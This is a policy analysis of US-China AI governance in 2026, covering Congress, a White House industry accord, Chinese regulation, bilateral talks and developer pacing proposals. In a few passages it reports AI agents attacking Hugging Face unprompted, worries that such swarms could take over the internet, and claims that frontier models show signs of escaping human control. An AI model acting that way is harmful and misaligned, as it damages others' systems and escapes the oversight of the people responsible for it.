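The FRONTIER Act's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has called the legislative process "frustratingly slow" (Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, supporters have tried to pass bills by unanimous consent, which any senator can refuse. Rand Paul blocked the emergency button bill this way, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions (News (2026), *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). A Republican objection also stopped a safety bill from Mark Warner, a Democrat (Belmore (2026), *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). By the end of September it was unclear whether the Senate negotiators would introduce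 a bill before the election (Everett and Gold (2026), *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

The midterm elections in November may change this. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and the new Congress meets in January. Trump suggested in September that existing powers were enough, so he would not sign new rules for AI. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A formal treaty with China would also need 67 votes in the Senate. A president can make a less formal agreement alone, but would still need a law authorising any order to the companies.

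### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term that the administration now uses for AI. The executives lead or represent Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, so the accord covers all five of the leading American developers and their main chip supplier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks that each company should set up:

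- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including whether it hacks into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord creates no legal duties. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". He also talked about setting up a committee of roughly ten people to oversee the industry. The signatories agreed that it might make sense to turn the measures into law later, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

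Having so few developers evidently made this easier, since the president could get all the main ones to sign a short accord in one afternoon. But a company could meet all four commitments while training larger models as fast as it liked, and the accord sets no penalty for dropping out. Amazon and Microsoft, the American companies most likely to join the leading group, have not signed.

The outside audits could still help an agreement with China. If evaluators learned to check what happens inside a training programme, and companies got used to having them there, governments would have fewer practical problems to solve when verifying a limit. But companies would be far less willing to admit Chinese inspectors than American auditors they had agreed to work with.

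### Beijing's rules and informal control

China's main binding rules for this kind of AI are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. A company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities, who can order it to suspend a service that breaks the rules. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company could therefore train a far more capable model and use it for its own research without being subject to them.

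The AI Safety Governance Framework, now in its third version, covers a wider range of risks, but companies do not have to follow it. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Such standards could cover training, and a broader law may follow, but the promise leaves the law's contents open.

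Beijing can do more than its written rules provide for. The Communist Party has branches inside large private companies, and regulators can hold up licences, share listings and purchases. In November 2020, regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. A Chinese AI company could not expect to defeat such an order in court, although an American company might.

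More recently, Beijing delayed purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip, which Chinese companies badly wanted, because officials worried about depending on American technology, as Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society explains in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. In November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, still described a "paucity of orders" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Beijing could apparently make its developers go without chips that could have greatly increased their computing power, even while they were behind.

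It did so to make China more self-reliant, which is little evidence of whether it would hold developers back for safety. Lee thinks Beijing also sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, and expects it to tighten rules and speed up deployment at the same time. Informal control also complicates an agreement, because Washington cannot easily tell whether Beijing has given its companies a private instruction or quietly withdrawn one. American orders tend to become public through leaks, lawsuits and company statements, as the one to Anthropic did within hours.

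The Chinese government can probably restrain its own developers. The US government probably has only some of the power it would need, though Congress could supply the rest by passing a law. It is less clear whether China is willing to restrain its developers, and the record of the talks is the best evidence on that.

### What the two governments have agreed since 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, at a summit in Peru, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A White House statement and an official Chinese summary both included this point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The commitment concerned the two governments' own armed forces and imposed no obligations on AI companies.

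The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Trump's May 2026 visit to Beijing reports agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The two leaders discussed a dialogue on AI but did not set one up. Lee attributes the interest in AI risk partly to Anthropic's limited release of Mythos that spring. Chinese officials at first suspected that it was American hype or a pretext for denying China access, but later began to worry that American companies would develop powerful hacking tools and withhold them from China, leaving Chinese telecoms and logistics networks exposed.

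By July the governments were planning formal talks. Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington had asked for them because it feared losing the AI race, after China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries (Asia Times, 2026). Relations worsened in early September, when US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, but the talks went ahead. On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, China's top economic official, in New York and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive" and described them as part of consultations on trade and the economy.

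Xi's visit to Washington a few days later produced the first standing arrangements. The governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting by November, and to open a channel for communicating about incidents. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry confirmed both as part of an eight-point consensus. Trump wrote that Xi liked the new name for the technology, but the ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording".

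Berkowitz noted that the White House had not explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Earlier hotlines give some reason to doubt that the channel would work. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts (The Straits Times, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

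Xi and Trump described the purpose of these arrangements differently. Xi called for AI development that is "always under human control". Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and added that this was China's position too (Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*). Four days after the summit ended, he said the United States should not "stifle" AI with restrictions. He was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. Beijing was more positive about the talks, which it called an "important pathway" for advancing AI (Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026)).

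On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be a first step from a hotline towards shared standards.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This covers far more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but in a weaker form. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement from the talks included it. In Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said only that the countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Neither side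 has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

The word "major" is also vague. A person could approve an operation that machines then carried out. In September, the Pentagon announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommended.

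Trump's statements in Shenzhen and just afterwards are hard to reconcile. He told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that he also said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Frudd also quotes him as saying that "whoever wins SI wins". The two presidents expect to meet again this month at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put some of this in writing.

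### What the developers have proposed

The companies have asked for more than either government has offered. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that it was needed because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet. By pacing, he meant giving companies enough time to make each model safe and having outsiders confirm it, but he ruled out a halt to training.

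In the first step, each company would give outside evaluators access like that of its own employees, so that the evaluators could check training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this immediately. The White House accord, signed less than three weeks later, also calls for outside evaluators but does not promise them similar access.

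In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some of this would be "legally challenging" and would need the government's help. The obvious obstacle is antitrust law, since competitors who agree to delay their products may look like a cartel. The United States could remove that obstacle without any concession from China. In the third step, democratic governments would try to reach similar agreements with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible". Amodei did not insist on this order.

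OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed with the call to slow down, but Trump did not. He asked when an industry's leaders had ever requested regulation that would bankrupt them, and called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax".

On 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed a different mechanism, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Laboratories would agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability, and would raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough for the next level. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

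They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probability *pᵢ* to each word or part of a word that actually comes next, then over *N* of them

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p₁* + ln *p₂* + … + ln *p_N*) ÷ *N*)

A model that gave the correct continuation a 10% chance every time would score 10, and one that gave it 20% would score 5, so a lower score means better prediction. The measure takes little computation and doesn't depend on any particular exam. It would also continue to work if software became more efficient, whereas a limit in FLOP would have to keep falling.

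Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. This last stage of training can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit and still build a far more capable agent. Under an agreement with China, inspectors would also need to run the other country's best models to check their scores, which is more intrusive than counting chips.

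Like any cap on capability, OpenAI's proposal would also favour Chinese developers, who could catch up while the American leaders waited at each limit.

### How far cooperation could go

Sceptics expect the talks to change little. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore thinks a notification system is easily achievable, but that companies in both countries will keep seeking an advantage. He also points out that the talks exclude the private sector, which builds nearly all the systems under discussion. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, sees room for cooperation only where interests coincide, because Beijing believes the United States wants to widen its lead. The Council on Foreign Relations discussed an earlier Anthropic proposal before Amodei's essay appeared, and stressed that many laboratories in different countries would have to stop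 under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped.

Others are more hopeful. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising after the Beijing summit. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that an incident channel requires only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society goes further in the DigiChina forum, suggesting that Washington consider letting China use advanced models to defend its infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks.

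The two camps disagree less than this suggests. The optimists recommend crisis communication and help with defence. None predicts a shared limit on how capable models may become, and Trump's adviser David Sacks says China has already rejected a slowdown. Chinese officials object to measures that could prevent their country from catching up, and Bessent says the United States "must stay ahead". On present evidence, a working incident channel and some exchange of testing methods are likely, but a limit on the pace of development is unlikely while Trump is president.

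That judgment could soon be out of date. In May the two countries had no standing talks on AI, and by November they had a dialogue, a channel and an understanding on military decisions. Each move followed a shock, first Mythos and then the attack on Hugging Face. Official opinion in China may also be shifting. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), a November essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. If the Chinese government believed this, it would have its own reason to accept limits, even if it distrusted American motives.

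Britain has proposed involving more countries through the G20. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

The G20 has the right members for much of this. They include the United States, China and France, where Mistral is based, along with South Korea, Japan and Saudi Arabia, which plan large data centres. The Netherlands takes part only through the European Union. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, is not a member, and China would oppose giving it a seat. The group works by consensus and its declarations are not binding, so Trump, who dislikes "globalist regulation", could reduce the compact to general principles.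 Even so, the compact's proposals on oversight and independent checks resemble what Bessent has already offered to discuss with China and what six American companies have signed.
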